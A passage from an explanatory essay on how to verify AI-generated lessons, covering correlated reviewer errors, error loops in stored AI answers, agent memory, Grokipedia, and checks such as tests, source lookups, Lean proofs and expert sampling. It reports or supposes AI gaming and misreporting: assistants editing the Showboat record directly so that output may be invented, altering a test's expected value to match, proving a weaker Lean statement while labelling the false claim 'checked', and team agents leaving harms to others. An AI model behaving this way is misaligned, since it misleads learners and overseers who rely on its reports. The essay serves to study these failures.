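| Two, where the second misses 80% of what the first missed | 16 | 857 | 1.8% |

One review removes more than half of the errors. Another review can help a lot or only a little, depending on the overlap. Only the last column matters to a reader of the finished course, and the student can't calculate its values without knowing the correlation.

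A more skilled second reviewer can make up for missing some of the same errors as the first. If the second reviewer missed only 20% of the errors and its misses still had a correlation of 0.31 with the first reviewer's, about 7 errors would remain, slightly fewer than the 8 left by an independent reviewer who misses 40%.

A second reviewer also adds false alarms. The first reviewer objects to about 48 true claims and the second to another 45. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, the second also finds 12 more real errors. If it misses 80% of what the first missed, it finds only 4. The student then has to check about 49 objections to find 4 mistakes, and may well stop reading them. Telling the assistant to make every suggested change doesn't solve this, because the assistant could replace true claims with false ones.

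A different model may raise different kinds of objections. Song classified the cross-model reviewers' 1,995 false alarms by keyword and found 136 that called a real feature or tool non-existent. The reason may be different training data, since a model can't recognise a product that appeared after its training. Nobody checked this classification, but a tutorial on recent software clearly runs this risk.

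Objections are easier to sort when they include something to check. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), AI reviewers examined changes to programs. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a change, 216 showed a specific input and its output, or a command and its result. Other reviews described a defect and still approved the change, so a reviewer's comments are worth reading even when the verdict is favourable.

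When every judge on a panel approves a claim, there is no objection to examine. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes measuring how often the judges miss the same corrupted facts, and checking risky approvals against a source. Replacing the judges with a different kind of model may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with models built specifically for marking work and found that their errors were correlated too, even for the vendors' more capable versions.

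### Reviewers who work as a team

The calculation assumes that each reviewer is as careful in a group as it is alone. Song's reviewers worked separately, but coding assistants can divide a job among several agents, each a model with its own role and tools. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that agents check less when they work in such teams.

In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but these goals conflicted. Either a single agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs built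 by teams than for those built by single agents. With Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, it was about 35 points lower, but with two less capable models the difference was 5 points or less.

To find out why, the researchers had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label what each agent did. Teams ran the complete program on real data less often. They also noticed harmful results less often and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Some agents left the problem to others or explained it away because it lay outside their part of the job. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the gap. Teams also did worse, by 3 to 17 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, but the same behaviours explained that gap consistently only for Opus 4.7.

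Adding reviewers didn't consistently bring teams back to the level of a single agent. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and review by the manager. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and one agent was responsible for the finished system, with permission to change any part of it.

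All the models were Claude models, and the scores measure how teams handled a trade-off between safety and cost, not how many factual errors they made. Still, a lesson is easy to divide in the same way, with one agent writing the text, another the simulation and a third the quiz. Each could approve its own part without anyone opening the finished page. An agent responsible for working through the whole lesson could catch a quiz that contradicts the text, but it would miss the wrong divisor if it would also have divided by n.

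## What happens when AI answers are stored and reused

Once the student has filed the variance lesson, the assistant may repeat the lesson's mistake in later answers, and the student may file those too.

### How one mistake gains support

Suppose that a month after filing the lesson, the student measures five reaction times and asks how much they vary. The assistant opens the wiki's variance page, divides by 5 instead of 4 and cites the page. The answer is clear and useful, so the student files it, as Karpathy recommends for good answers. Later, the student sees n − 1 in an online forum and asks whether n or n − 1 is right. The assistant finds the lesson, the variance page and the reaction-time analysis, which all use n. It replies that the wiki consistently supports n, and the student files that answer too.

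Four pages now favour n, but all of them trace back to one sentence in the lesson. This isn't obvious from the citations because each page cites another page in the wiki. On Karpathy's page, a commenter named lidorshimoni worried about hallucinations "slowly becoming the 'ground truth'" over many updates, and suggested tying each claim to a quotation from the original documents.

The assistant could also have broken the loop itself, since it would probably give the right divisor without the notes. So how far a mistake spreads depends on how often a model repeats falsehoods from its notes.

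### A store that never deletes anything

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, measured what happens when AI answers are stored and reused, starting with a store of ten records about an invented company. Some records gave the right figure for a fact such as its quarterly revenue, and the others gave that figure with one digit changed. At each of a run's 150 steps, software picked eight records at random, a model used them to answer a question about the figure, and the software added the answer to the store as a new record. The software never deleted anything, and the prompt didn't warn the model that some records might be wrong.

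The copy function, γ(φ), is the probability that the model gives a false answer when a fraction φ of the records it retrieves are false. The table shows measured values for three small open models.

| False records among the eight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 5% | 3% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 6% | 21% | 52% | 91% | 100% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1% | 13% | 27% | 59% | 86% | 100% |

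Let f be the false share of a store with n records. On average, one more answer changes f by

(chance of a false answer − f) / (n + 1)

The false share, f, therefore tends to grow when the next answer's chance of being false is higher than f. If one of a store's ten records is false, f is 10%. The false record is among the eight retrieved 80% of the time, and when it is, Phi-4 repeats it 5% of the time. The next answer then has a 0.8 × 0.05 = 4% chance of being false, so adding it to the store lowers f to about 9.5% on average.

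The false share would rise if 0.8 × γ(1/8) were more than 0.1, that is, if the model repeated a lone false record more than one time in eight. The threshold is the same for a larger store. In a store of n records, a lone false record makes up 1/n of the store and turns up in 8/n of the retrievals, so n cancels out.

### Runs that end near one extreme or the other

Chen and colleagues ran five models 44 times each, starting every run with a store of ten records, nine of them false. Of the 220 runs, 173 ended with at least 51% of the store false, 39 with at most 31% false, and eight in between. The average over all runs was 79%, but very few runs ended near that figure. No store could exceed 99.4% false, because each still held the one true record it started with.

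Two of Gemma's runs started the same way, with seven false records among the first eight retrieved. In one run, Gemma gave the right answer and went on to answer correctly in 148 of the 150 steps, and 7% of the records in the store were false at the end. In the other, Gemma repeated the false figure and never gave the right one, and 99.4% of the records were false at the end.

The probabilities in the table may explain why one answer can matter so much. With a single true record among ten, Gemma's chance of answering falsely is 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 94%. If it answers correctly, the store then has two true records among eleven. Gemma will retrieve both about half the time, and then it usually answers correctly, so its chance of a false answer drops to 51%. If its first answer is false, the chance stays at about 95%. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction of change after two steps matched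 the final outcome. Chen and colleagues say they can't derive from their equations why the outcome is decided so early. The calculation here fits Gemma better than models whose copy function rises gradually.

The average change poorly predicts how a single run will end. Gemma rarely repeats a lone false record, but 10 of its 20 runs that started with only one false record ended mostly false. The outcome depended heavily on which company and which false figure the run used.

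### Facts the model already knows

A model has no other information about an invented company, so when nine records out of ten agree, the majority is the sensible choice. The experiment shows that errors in such a store often go uncorrected, but it doesn't show that models accept false claims too easily.

Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 36 real capitals from Wikidata, a public database, using another real capital as the falsehood. In runs that started with one false record in ten, they compared how often the model copied a lone false record with the threshold of one in eight. This correctly indicated whether the share of false records would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs. But the copy rate came from the same run, so it wasn't a forecast. Only about 19 runs ended mostly false, so someone who always predicted a fall could have been correct in as many as 341.

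Models are less likely to repeat a falsehood when the true fact is familiar to them. When all eight retrieved records were false, models repeated the falsehood 71% of the time for the least familiar third of the facts, 41% for the most familiar third, and 100% for invented companies. For the two models tested on real facts, when 90% of the records were false at the start, they were still mostly false at the end in about 61 of 360 runs, compared with 67 of 88 when the company was invented.

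The student's wrong divisor is therefore less likely to spread throughout a wiki than an error in information the assistant has no other source for, such as a figure from a company's internal files. People build knowledge bases largely to hold such information.

### What helped and what made it worse

Among runs that received no true records from outside the loop, 47% ended mostly false. Among runs that received 15 such records, the figure was 40% when the records came at the end, 33% when they were spread evenly, and 20% when they came at the start. Each percentage is based on only 15 runs, but early records also worked best in a later test with 220 runs per schedule.

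Adding a true record lowers the share of false records more in a small store than in a large one. If nine of ten records are false, adding a true one lowers the false share from 90% to 82%. If 135 of 150 are false, the share falls only from 90% to 89.4%. For the student, an hour with a textbook therefore helps most before other pages build on the variance page.

Another rule admitted an answer only if it agreed with most of the retrieved records. This helped or made no difference when one record in ten was false, but when nine in ten were false, the stores ended about 99% false whichever model was answering, because the rule rejected correct answers. A lint that settles contradictions by counting the pages on each side would have the same weakness. Labels showing where each record came from weren't reliable either, since they made some models less likely to copy a falsehood and others more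 likely.

A store that never deletes anything still contains the right answer. When 90% of the records were false, four models answered correctly only 13% to 23% of the time. But when each model answered every question eight times, reading a new random selection of records each time, the right answer appeared at least once for 63% to 75% of the questions. Repeating a question can therefore reveal a problem that isn't visible from a single answer, as long as the model reads different records each time.

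That condition often fails in practice, because most systems retrieve the records that best match the question. When Chen and colleagues retrieved records this way, the search kept returning the same eight. Only 3% of the runs that started with 10% false records ended mostly false, compared with 53% under random selection. All of the runs that started with 90% false records ended mostly false. Matching made the initial majority, whether true or false, more likely to remain the majority, so the numbers from random selection don't apply to an ordinary knowledge base.

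Karpathy's wiki also differs in that the model rewrites its pages. A revision can remove an error or the last correct statement. Chen and colleagues' limits apply only to stores that keep everything, so they are a better guide to a growing collection of saved answers than to a page the assistant keeps revising. Most of the models tested were also small. Two larger ones did no better when the store started out 90% false. It ended mostly false in all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 14 of 20 with GPT-4o, but both models are well behind current ones.

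### Rules that come back after deletion

Assistants also save lessons about how to do things. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) studied agents that worked through simulated household tasks, online shopping and elementary science experiments. An agent could keep records of what it did and whether it succeeded, general rules it inferred from those records, or both.

A wrong rule can return after someone deletes it. Suppose an AI agent follows a rule to look for the microwave in the cupboards, and the search goes into its records. Someone then deletes the rule. The next time the agent draws lessons from its records, it finds the search and may write the same rule again.

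Their alternative is to keep the records and discard the rules. For each new task, the agent looks up similar past attempts and, if it seems worthwhile, works out some guidance from them, which it uses once and then discards. Averaged over three models and three kinds of task, agents that worked this way succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that kept only records, 49.0% for those that kept only rules, and 49.3% for those that kept both.

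A more direct comparison varied only whether the agent kept the guidance after using it. Discarding the guidance raised the success rate in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

This shows that keeping the rules hurt, but Wang and colleagues have only an association to suggest that wrong rules led to more wrong rules. They counted a rule as harmful if agents did worse on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, rules derived from work done under a harmful rule were more often harmful too. But agents might retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make those rules look harmful even if they weren't.

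Having another model screen the rules gave mixed results. In the shopping task, success rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 checked each new rule before the agent stored it. But adding the approved rules to the system that normally discards its guidance lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%. Rules that a capable model has approved can still hurt performance when the agent applies them to the wrong task.

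The equivalent for a knowledge base would be to work out each answer again from the source documents. In the Anthropic test described earlier, Claude did best with both the wiki and search, so discarding every stored conclusion would probably make its answers somewhat worse. A sensible compromise is to keep the pages but have the assistant go back to the sources whenever an answer matters.

### Finding everything that rests on an error

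Suppose the student reads the textbook and corrects the variance page. The standard deviation page will still give 2.83, the standard error page will still give 1.26, and the reaction-time analysis will still divide by 5 until someone finds and corrects them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, present a system that records which notes depend on which. In their example, a note about Hotel X supports a claim, and a booking decision uses that claim. When news arrives that the hotel is sold out on 10 January, the system marks the note as superseded, follows the links, marks the claim as needing verification and keeps the decision only as history. A similar note that doesn't depend on the first one stays active. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason no longer held.

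On 300 test questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best alternative made 29. Most of that advantage came from a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated. Without it, accuracy fell from 99% to 83%. When PACMI didn't follow links to mark dependent notes, it made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Each test case had only six notes, so the model usually saw the new information even when dependent notes weren't marked. Following links should matter more in a wiki with hundreds of pages, but this test doesn't show that. The model that answered the questions also graded the answers, though it had a written description of the correct behaviour for each question.

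The test did show a drawback of overwriting old notes. A method that rewrote them in place answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI, which keeps the original text, answered all of them correctly.

PACMI also started with dependency links already in place, which a wiki doesn't have. An ordinary link shows that two pages are related, but not that one depends on the other. The student could have the assistant list, on every page it writes, the pages and documents it used. After correcting the variance page, the student could then use these lists to find the other pages to recheck, provided the lists are complete.

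### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is a public encyclopedia that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, writes and edits. Musk launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth".

For *What did Elon change?* (2025), Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded nearly all of Grokipedia's 885,279 articles within days. They found that 56% carried a notice that the content was adapted from Wikipedia. The rest were less similar to Wikipedia on average, but some also contained text copied from it word for word. For example, Grokipedia's article on an Indian power station had no notice but contained the same slip as Wikipedia's, "Commissioned on 1996". Only about one in 100,000 of Grokipedia's citations pointed to Wikipedia or its sister sites.

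A person who checks one encyclopedia against the other may therefore find the same mistake in both and take the agreement as confirmation, and so could an assistant that searches the web. As in the student's case, the two sources look independent but have one origin, and here the mistake can mislead the public.

Where Grok departed from Wikipedia, its sources were often worse. Wikipedia's editors rate websites they have discussed, and the lowest rating is "blacklisted". Among the articles without a notice, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia naturally follows its own ratings more closely than a rival does, and Triedman does part-time contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, but Grok's sources also scored worse on ratings from outside Wikipedia. Only the articles with a notice had a public log of Grok's edits, so readers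 had no such record for the articles Grok had changed most.

Triedman and Mantzarlis found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources than among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) classified the citations in prominent articles and found the opposite. In 200 pairs of articles on core topics, collected in September 2026, Grokipedia's article had the lower share of academic sources 88% of the time. Grokipedia also cited fewer sources per thousand words.

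Neither comparison measures accuracy, and *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) leaves it out to study how the text is selected and reworded. *LLMPEDIA* checked individual claims, but it compared Grokipedia with its own encyclopedia, which models wrote from memory. Grokipedia's share of true claims was 6.9 percentage points lower when the evidence came from Wikipedia and 2.9 points lower when it came from the web. Its share of false claims was more than twice as high, even though its wording was much closer to Wikipedia's. The same people built the higher-scoring encyclopedia and ran the comparison, and a model chose which claims to check. None of this establishes how often Grokipedia is wrong compared with Wikipedia.

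### Model collapse

AI-written articles can also end up in the training data of later models. If developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier ones, the models can lose rare material and variety, a problem known as model collapse. According to the research that Chen and colleagues review, developers can avoid this by adding generated text to the real data instead of replacing the real data.

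The storage loop changes the model's notes without any training, so it can start within a few sessions. The student can also stop it without a new model, by correcting the variance page and every page that relied on it.

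## Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement

The student has to find out that the variance page is wrong before correcting it. Other models may make the same mistake, but the student can also run the lesson's code, test the formula against a known answer, look up the sources, use software to check a proof, or consult a statistician. A model may still do much of the work, such as writing the test program, but whether the lesson passes no longer depends on the model's judgement.

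Each of these checks tests something narrower than whether the lesson is correct, so the student needs to know exactly what a pass shows.

### Running the code

In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built* (2026), Willison explains that he built Showboat, the tool behind the walkthrough of his slide app, so that assistants could demonstrate their work with few opportunities to cheat. Showboat writes each command's output into the document, so the assistant doesn't have to copy it.

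Such a record shows what a command printed when it ran on one computer at one time. The command may still fail for a learner with a different version of the program, and the explanation beside it may be wrong.

The document is also an ordinary text file, and Willison has seen assistants edit it directly instead of using Showboat, so the output on the page may be invented, and a reader can't tell by looking. Showboat has a command that reruns the whole document and checks whether anything has changed, though Willison isn't entirely convinced by its design. Rerunning the document should expose invented output, but it will also flag genuine output that contains the current time. Students should run this command themselves instead of asking the assistant for the result.

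Showboat can also test a tutorial that somebody else wrote. In *14 posts tagged “showboat”*, Willison (2026) describes giving Claude an OpenAI guide and asking it to replay the guide's examples, then try its own experiments. Replaying examples is a good way to check any lesson about software, because a wrong command usually fails or prints something unexpected.

For web pages, Willison wrote a companion tool, Rodney, which lets an assistant open a page in a browser, click on things and take screenshots. A screenshot would have shown that the drawings in Anthropic's anatomy explorer were invisible. Screenshots taken before and after moving a slider can show that the slider does nothing.

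Many errors don't stop a program or leave a blank screen. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about logic bugs, in which software breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The sloping-block simulation with the missing cos θ has such a bug, and catching it requires knowing what the acceleration should be.

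### Testing against a known answer

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. Suppose the student asks the assistant to test the variance tutorial. The assistant reuses the wiki's sample, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, and the wiki's figure of 8 as the expected value. The tutorial's code also returns 8, so the test passes.

This test would catch a typing mistake in the code but not an error in the formula, because the assistant used the same formula to calculate the expected value.

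A better test starts from a population whose variance is known without the formula. A fair coin with −1 on one side and +1 on the other has a mean of 0, and every toss lands at a distance of 1 from the mean, so the variance is exactly 1. A short program can toss the coin five times, apply the tutorial's formula, repeat this 10,000 times and average the results. The average should be very close to 1 if the formula gives an unbiased estimate, but it will be about 0.8.

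The student doesn't have to trust the program either, because five tosses can fall in only 32 equally likely ways.

| Result of five tosses | Ways it can happen | Estimate when dividing by 5 | Estimate when dividing by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four of one, one of the other | 10 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Three of one, two of the other | 20 | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| Average over all 32 | | 0.80 | 1.00 |

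Dividing by n is therefore biased, and for this coin it never reaches the true value. An assistant that gets the rule wrong could still write this test correctly, because the expected value of 1 comes from the coin. This one counterexample is enough to reject n. It doesn't prove that n − 1 is right for every population, but the algebra at the start of this example does.

The test can still go wrong. If the assistant had used samples of a thousand instead of five, the average would have been 0.999, and a test that allowed an error of 1% would have passed. The assistant might also see the 0.8, assume the test was wrong, and change the expected value to 0.8. *Verifying AI-Written Code with Independent Checks* (2026) warns against this and recommends writing down the expected result before running anything.

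That article also shows why comparing two programs isn't enough. In its exercise, two programs read the labels at the top of a text file, some of which are grouped. One program is a well-known library that reads the groups correctly, and the other is faulty and flattens them. When the exercise deliberately flattens the library's output too, the two outputs match each other, but neither matches the expected result written beforehand. The student could make the same mistake by comparing the tutorial with NumPy, a popular Python library. NumPy's variance function divides by n by default, as its documentation describes, so its result would match the tutorial's even though neither is the unbiased estimate.

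Extreme cases often provide an expected value for checking a simulation. If the learner tilts the slope until it is vertical, the block no longer presses against it, so there is no friction and the block should fall freely at 9.81 metres per second squared. With f = 0.3, the faulty formula gives 9.81 × (1 − 0.3) = 6.87. A student who has never seen the correct formula could work out that something is wrong.

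Cook's *Automation and Validation* describes two other sources of evidence. The first, which Cook calls a certificate, is available when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Solving an equation on a quiz may take a long calculation, but anyone can put the answer from the key back into the equation and see whether both sides match. The second is a consistency check, such as whether a simulation conserves energy. A program that fails one is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still have other errors.

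A consistency check can miss an error. In an example from the article on independent checks, a script that compares word counts accepts either "Keep the tail" or "Drop the tail" because both contain three words.

### Looking up the source

Most claims in a history or biology lesson can't be checked by running a program, so the strongest evidence is usually a source. Checking a source means establishing that it exists, that it contains the quoted passage, and that the passage supports the claim.

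Software can determine whether a source exists if it has something specific to look up. Most journal articles have a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to a public record. If the DOI in a lesson leads nowhere, something is wrong with the reference. If it leads to a record, the software should also check that the title, authors and year match those in the lesson, because a model can attach a real DOI to the wrong article. This check would probably have caught the false author names that Song's first AI review missed.

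A quotation check searches the original document for the quoted words. A match proves that the words are there, but a failed search is weaker evidence that they are absent, because text extracted from a table or a scanned page is often garbled. In the study of climate publications described earlier, most of the unmatched passages involved tables or figures. Someone should look at an unmatched passage before concluding that the model invented it.

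Deciding whether a passage supports a claim requires reading the passage. Suppose a textbook says "Dividing by n gives an unbiased estimate when the population mean is known", and the student's lesson quotes only the first seven words. The book exists and contains those words, so both software checks pass. A person who reads the whole sentence will see that it covers a different case. A model can read it too, but its verdict is again a judgement, so the student should look at the passage when the claim matters.

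Some software tries to judge citations by their features instead of looking them up. A small simulation in July 2026 tested fixed rules for doing this. Each citation started with 100 points and lost some for an old date, a doubtful type of website, a site with a bad record or warning signs in the text. The rules rejected any citation that fell below a threshold. The simulation drew about 48 genuine citations and 52 false ones at random.

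The rules rejected no genuine citations but caught only 19 of the 52 false ones, giving 100% precision, 37% recall and an F1 score of 54%. Most of the rejected citations came from obviously bad sites or used the language of conspiracy theories. False health claims without those signs often passed.

The false entries were artificial and many were easy to spot, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real lessons. The rules also didn't check the citations against a public register, which would be a better way to find invented references. Such a system gives a definite reason for each rejection, which a person can look at. An acceptance means only that no rule applied, so it is safer to label the citation "no problem found" than "verified".

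Source matching also can't detect a mistake in the source itself, so a standard textbook is a safer choice than a web page.

### Having software check a proof

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, is software in which people or models write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The user supplies a statement and a proof, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for LLMs. If a model hallucinates a step, the kernel rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

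Computer checking lets people rely on proofs that nobody could read. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the theorem lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians at Axiom directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

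The work also exposed errors in the published proofs. Most were typing mistakes, wrong entries in tables or missing conditions, but 34 were more serious. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which is true but had a faulty proof, according to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). A lesson that faithfully summarised that proof would have passed any comparison with its source, even though the proof was wrong.

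The same method works for software. A fuzz test feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see if any crash it. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. These proofs cover every input up to a certain size, not just the ones a fuzz test tries.

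The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) apply to 239 test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of computer. Within those limits, they guarantee that the programs will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They don't show that the libraries are secure, and the libraries may still contain other bugs, such as dividing by n instead of n − 1, which gives a wrong answer without causing a crash.

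### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but it can't tell whether that is the statement somebody meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a short example. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers a, b and c, and a whole number n of at least 3. According to the theorem,

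aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The post's Lean version of this uses the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement looks right but is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any proof of it.

That mistake makes a true theorem false, so a failed proof would expose it. A mistake that weakens the statement is more dangerous because the proof can succeed. Suppose the student asks an assistant to prove in Lean the false claim that dividing by n gives an unbiased estimate of the variance. The assistant could instead prove that the estimate gets closer to the true variance as the sample grows, which is true, and put "checked in Lean" beside the false claim in the lesson.

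Readers can easily make a similar mistake with real results by assuming that the Lean code released with a paper proves its main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of 290 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

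A program can also pass a proof checker and still be wrong. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, studied code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A Dafny program can include a postcondition, a statement that its result must satisfy. In one of their examples, a program is supposed to return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result isn't negative. The checker therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the correct result for the list 5, 3, 7 is 7.

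Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote ten programs for each of 164 simple tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things like whether the program would finish, but no general property of its answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate description of the task.

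Many of the other programs may have been correct. The method didn't ask the model for postconditions, and a few programs had useful ones that didn't refer to the separate description. Still, the 99.1% verification rate shouldn't be read as the share of programs that are correct. Even in the researchers' own system, which requires postconditions to refer to that description, 11.5% of accepted programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another failed tests that the system hadn't seen.

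The remedy, much as with the variance test, is to get the statement from a source other than the proof's author. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a tool called comparator that does this. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in a separate file, and the tool checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted assumptions and passes checks by several independently written kernels. The manual recommends this for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

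A person still has to read the statement, which is often easy but can be very hard. Xena mentions a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

The kernel can have bugs. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, in July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a formal report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) says that the bug could fool comparator too. An independent checker didn't have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

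Such bugs are rare, and a wrong proof must exploit one to be accepted. Cook considers it far more likely that somebody has proved the wrong thing. Cook once looked at aircraft collision-avoidance software whose proof of correctness assumed that both objects flew at exactly constant speed and exactly the same height. The software would be unnecessary if aircraft flew that way.

Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents a Lean version of a 7,500-page open reference on algebraic geometry, with permanent tags linking every item in the Lean library to the matching passage in the text. An assistant that uses this library can build on results that Lean's kernel has checked. Linting an ordinary wiki can't provide that assurance. But nearly everything in the Stacks Project is a definition or a theorem, which is unusual for a reference work. A kernel can't check a date, a drug's side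 effects or a claim about what caused a war, nor can it check whether an explanation will make sense to a beginner.

### Asking an expert to check a sample

A competent person can check nearly every part of a lesson, including whether it leaves out something important, but checking takes a long time. If a statistician needs five minutes to check one claim properly, a course with 1,000 claims would take about 83 hours.

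Checking a random sample is much cheaper, and it limits how bad the rest can be. Let p be the share of claims that are wrong. The chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of 60 claims contains no errors, the upper limit on the course's error rate is 3/60, or 5%. If 5% or more of the course's claims were wrong, fewer than one in twenty samples of this size would contain no errors. Statisticians therefore say that the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. Checking the 60 claims takes five hours. Lowering the limit to 1% requires checking 300 claims and finding no errors, which takes 25 hours.

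If the expert finds one error among the 60, the limit rises to about 8%. If the expert finds several, the student should probably stop sampling and have the assistant rewrite the material from better sources.

The calculation requires choosing claims at random. The student shouldn't take the first 60, since introductions tend to cover the best-known facts, or let the assistant choose the sample. A spreadsheet with a numbered list of claims and a random number function is enough. Someone also has to check that the list is complete, because a claim missing from it can't be sampled.

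It also assumes that the expert notices every error in the sample. If the expert notices only 70% of them, finding no errors in 60 claims gives a limit of 3 / (0.7 × 60), or about 7%.

Experts miss things even in material they know well. *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) describes a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann published in 1976. Scott Kominers had taught it dozens of times, assigned it to students at Harvard and used it in research. Then Axiom's proof-checking system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Kominers called some colleagues, who replied along the lines of "that makes sense. Aumann knows this". People who trust a result have little reason to examine every step, and an expert reading a lesson may fill in a missing step without noticing.

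Finding no errors in a sample doesn't show that any particular claim outside it is correct. If the false sentence about n is the only error among 1,000 claims, a sample of 60 has a 6% chance of including it. The expert should therefore check every claim that could do serious damage, such as a drug dose, and every answer in the quiz, since an answer key is short. The expert can then sample the remaining claims.

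Sampling also can't find what the course leaves out, because a missing topic isn't on the list of claims. To find omissions, the expert can write down the essential points before opening the lesson, then look for them. For the student's tutorial, a statistician's list would almost certainly include why the divisor is n − 1.

### The strongest check for each part of a tutorial

Few lessons need every check. The table matches each part of a tutorial to the strongest one that is normally available.

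| Part of the tutorial | Strongest available check | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and code examples | Run each one on a fresh computer and record the real output | The explanation of what the code does |
| Simulation | Compare it with cases whose answers come from outside its formula, such as a vertical slope | Its behaviour in cases nobody tried |
| Mathematical claim | Formal proof of a statement that a person has read, or a test with a known answer | The proof may cover a weaker claim, and the test only one case |
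| Reference or quotation | Look up the record and search the original for the words | Whether the passage supports the claim |
| Other factual claim | A person compares it with a reliable source, for all claims or a random sample | An error in the source, or in a claim outside the sample |
| Labels on a figure | A script compares them with an expert-made catalogue, or a person with a reference drawing | The text that accompanies each label |
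| Answer key | Work out or look up every answer without seeing the key | Whether the questions test understanding |
| Order, emphasis and omissions | An expert lists the essential points first, then reads the lesson | Whether beginners can follow it |

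## How accurate AI-made teaching material is, and whether learners notice its errors

Few people who ask for a lesson will run every check in that table. Nguyen, Nguyen and Ogburn (2026) ran some of them on a whole course and published the results, including the bad ones, in *AI-accelerated End-to-End Framework for Rapid Professional Upskilling*.

### Nineteen examples out of twenty

The course prepares professionals for NVIDIA's new exam on AI agents. AI drafted a knowledge base of about 3,000 pages, while people designed the syllabus and listed common misconceptions for the quiz questions to test. Mistakes are likely because the subject is new and has little teaching material. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study in which models hallucinated on 60% of questions about topics newer than their training data.

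The plan was to check the drafts automatically and then have subject experts review them. The automated checks found 95% accuracy on a sample of 20 examples and no invalid references among 268. But only five of ten chapters met the standard for how the teaching progresses, and the experts' approval was "not yet fully evidenced in execution records".

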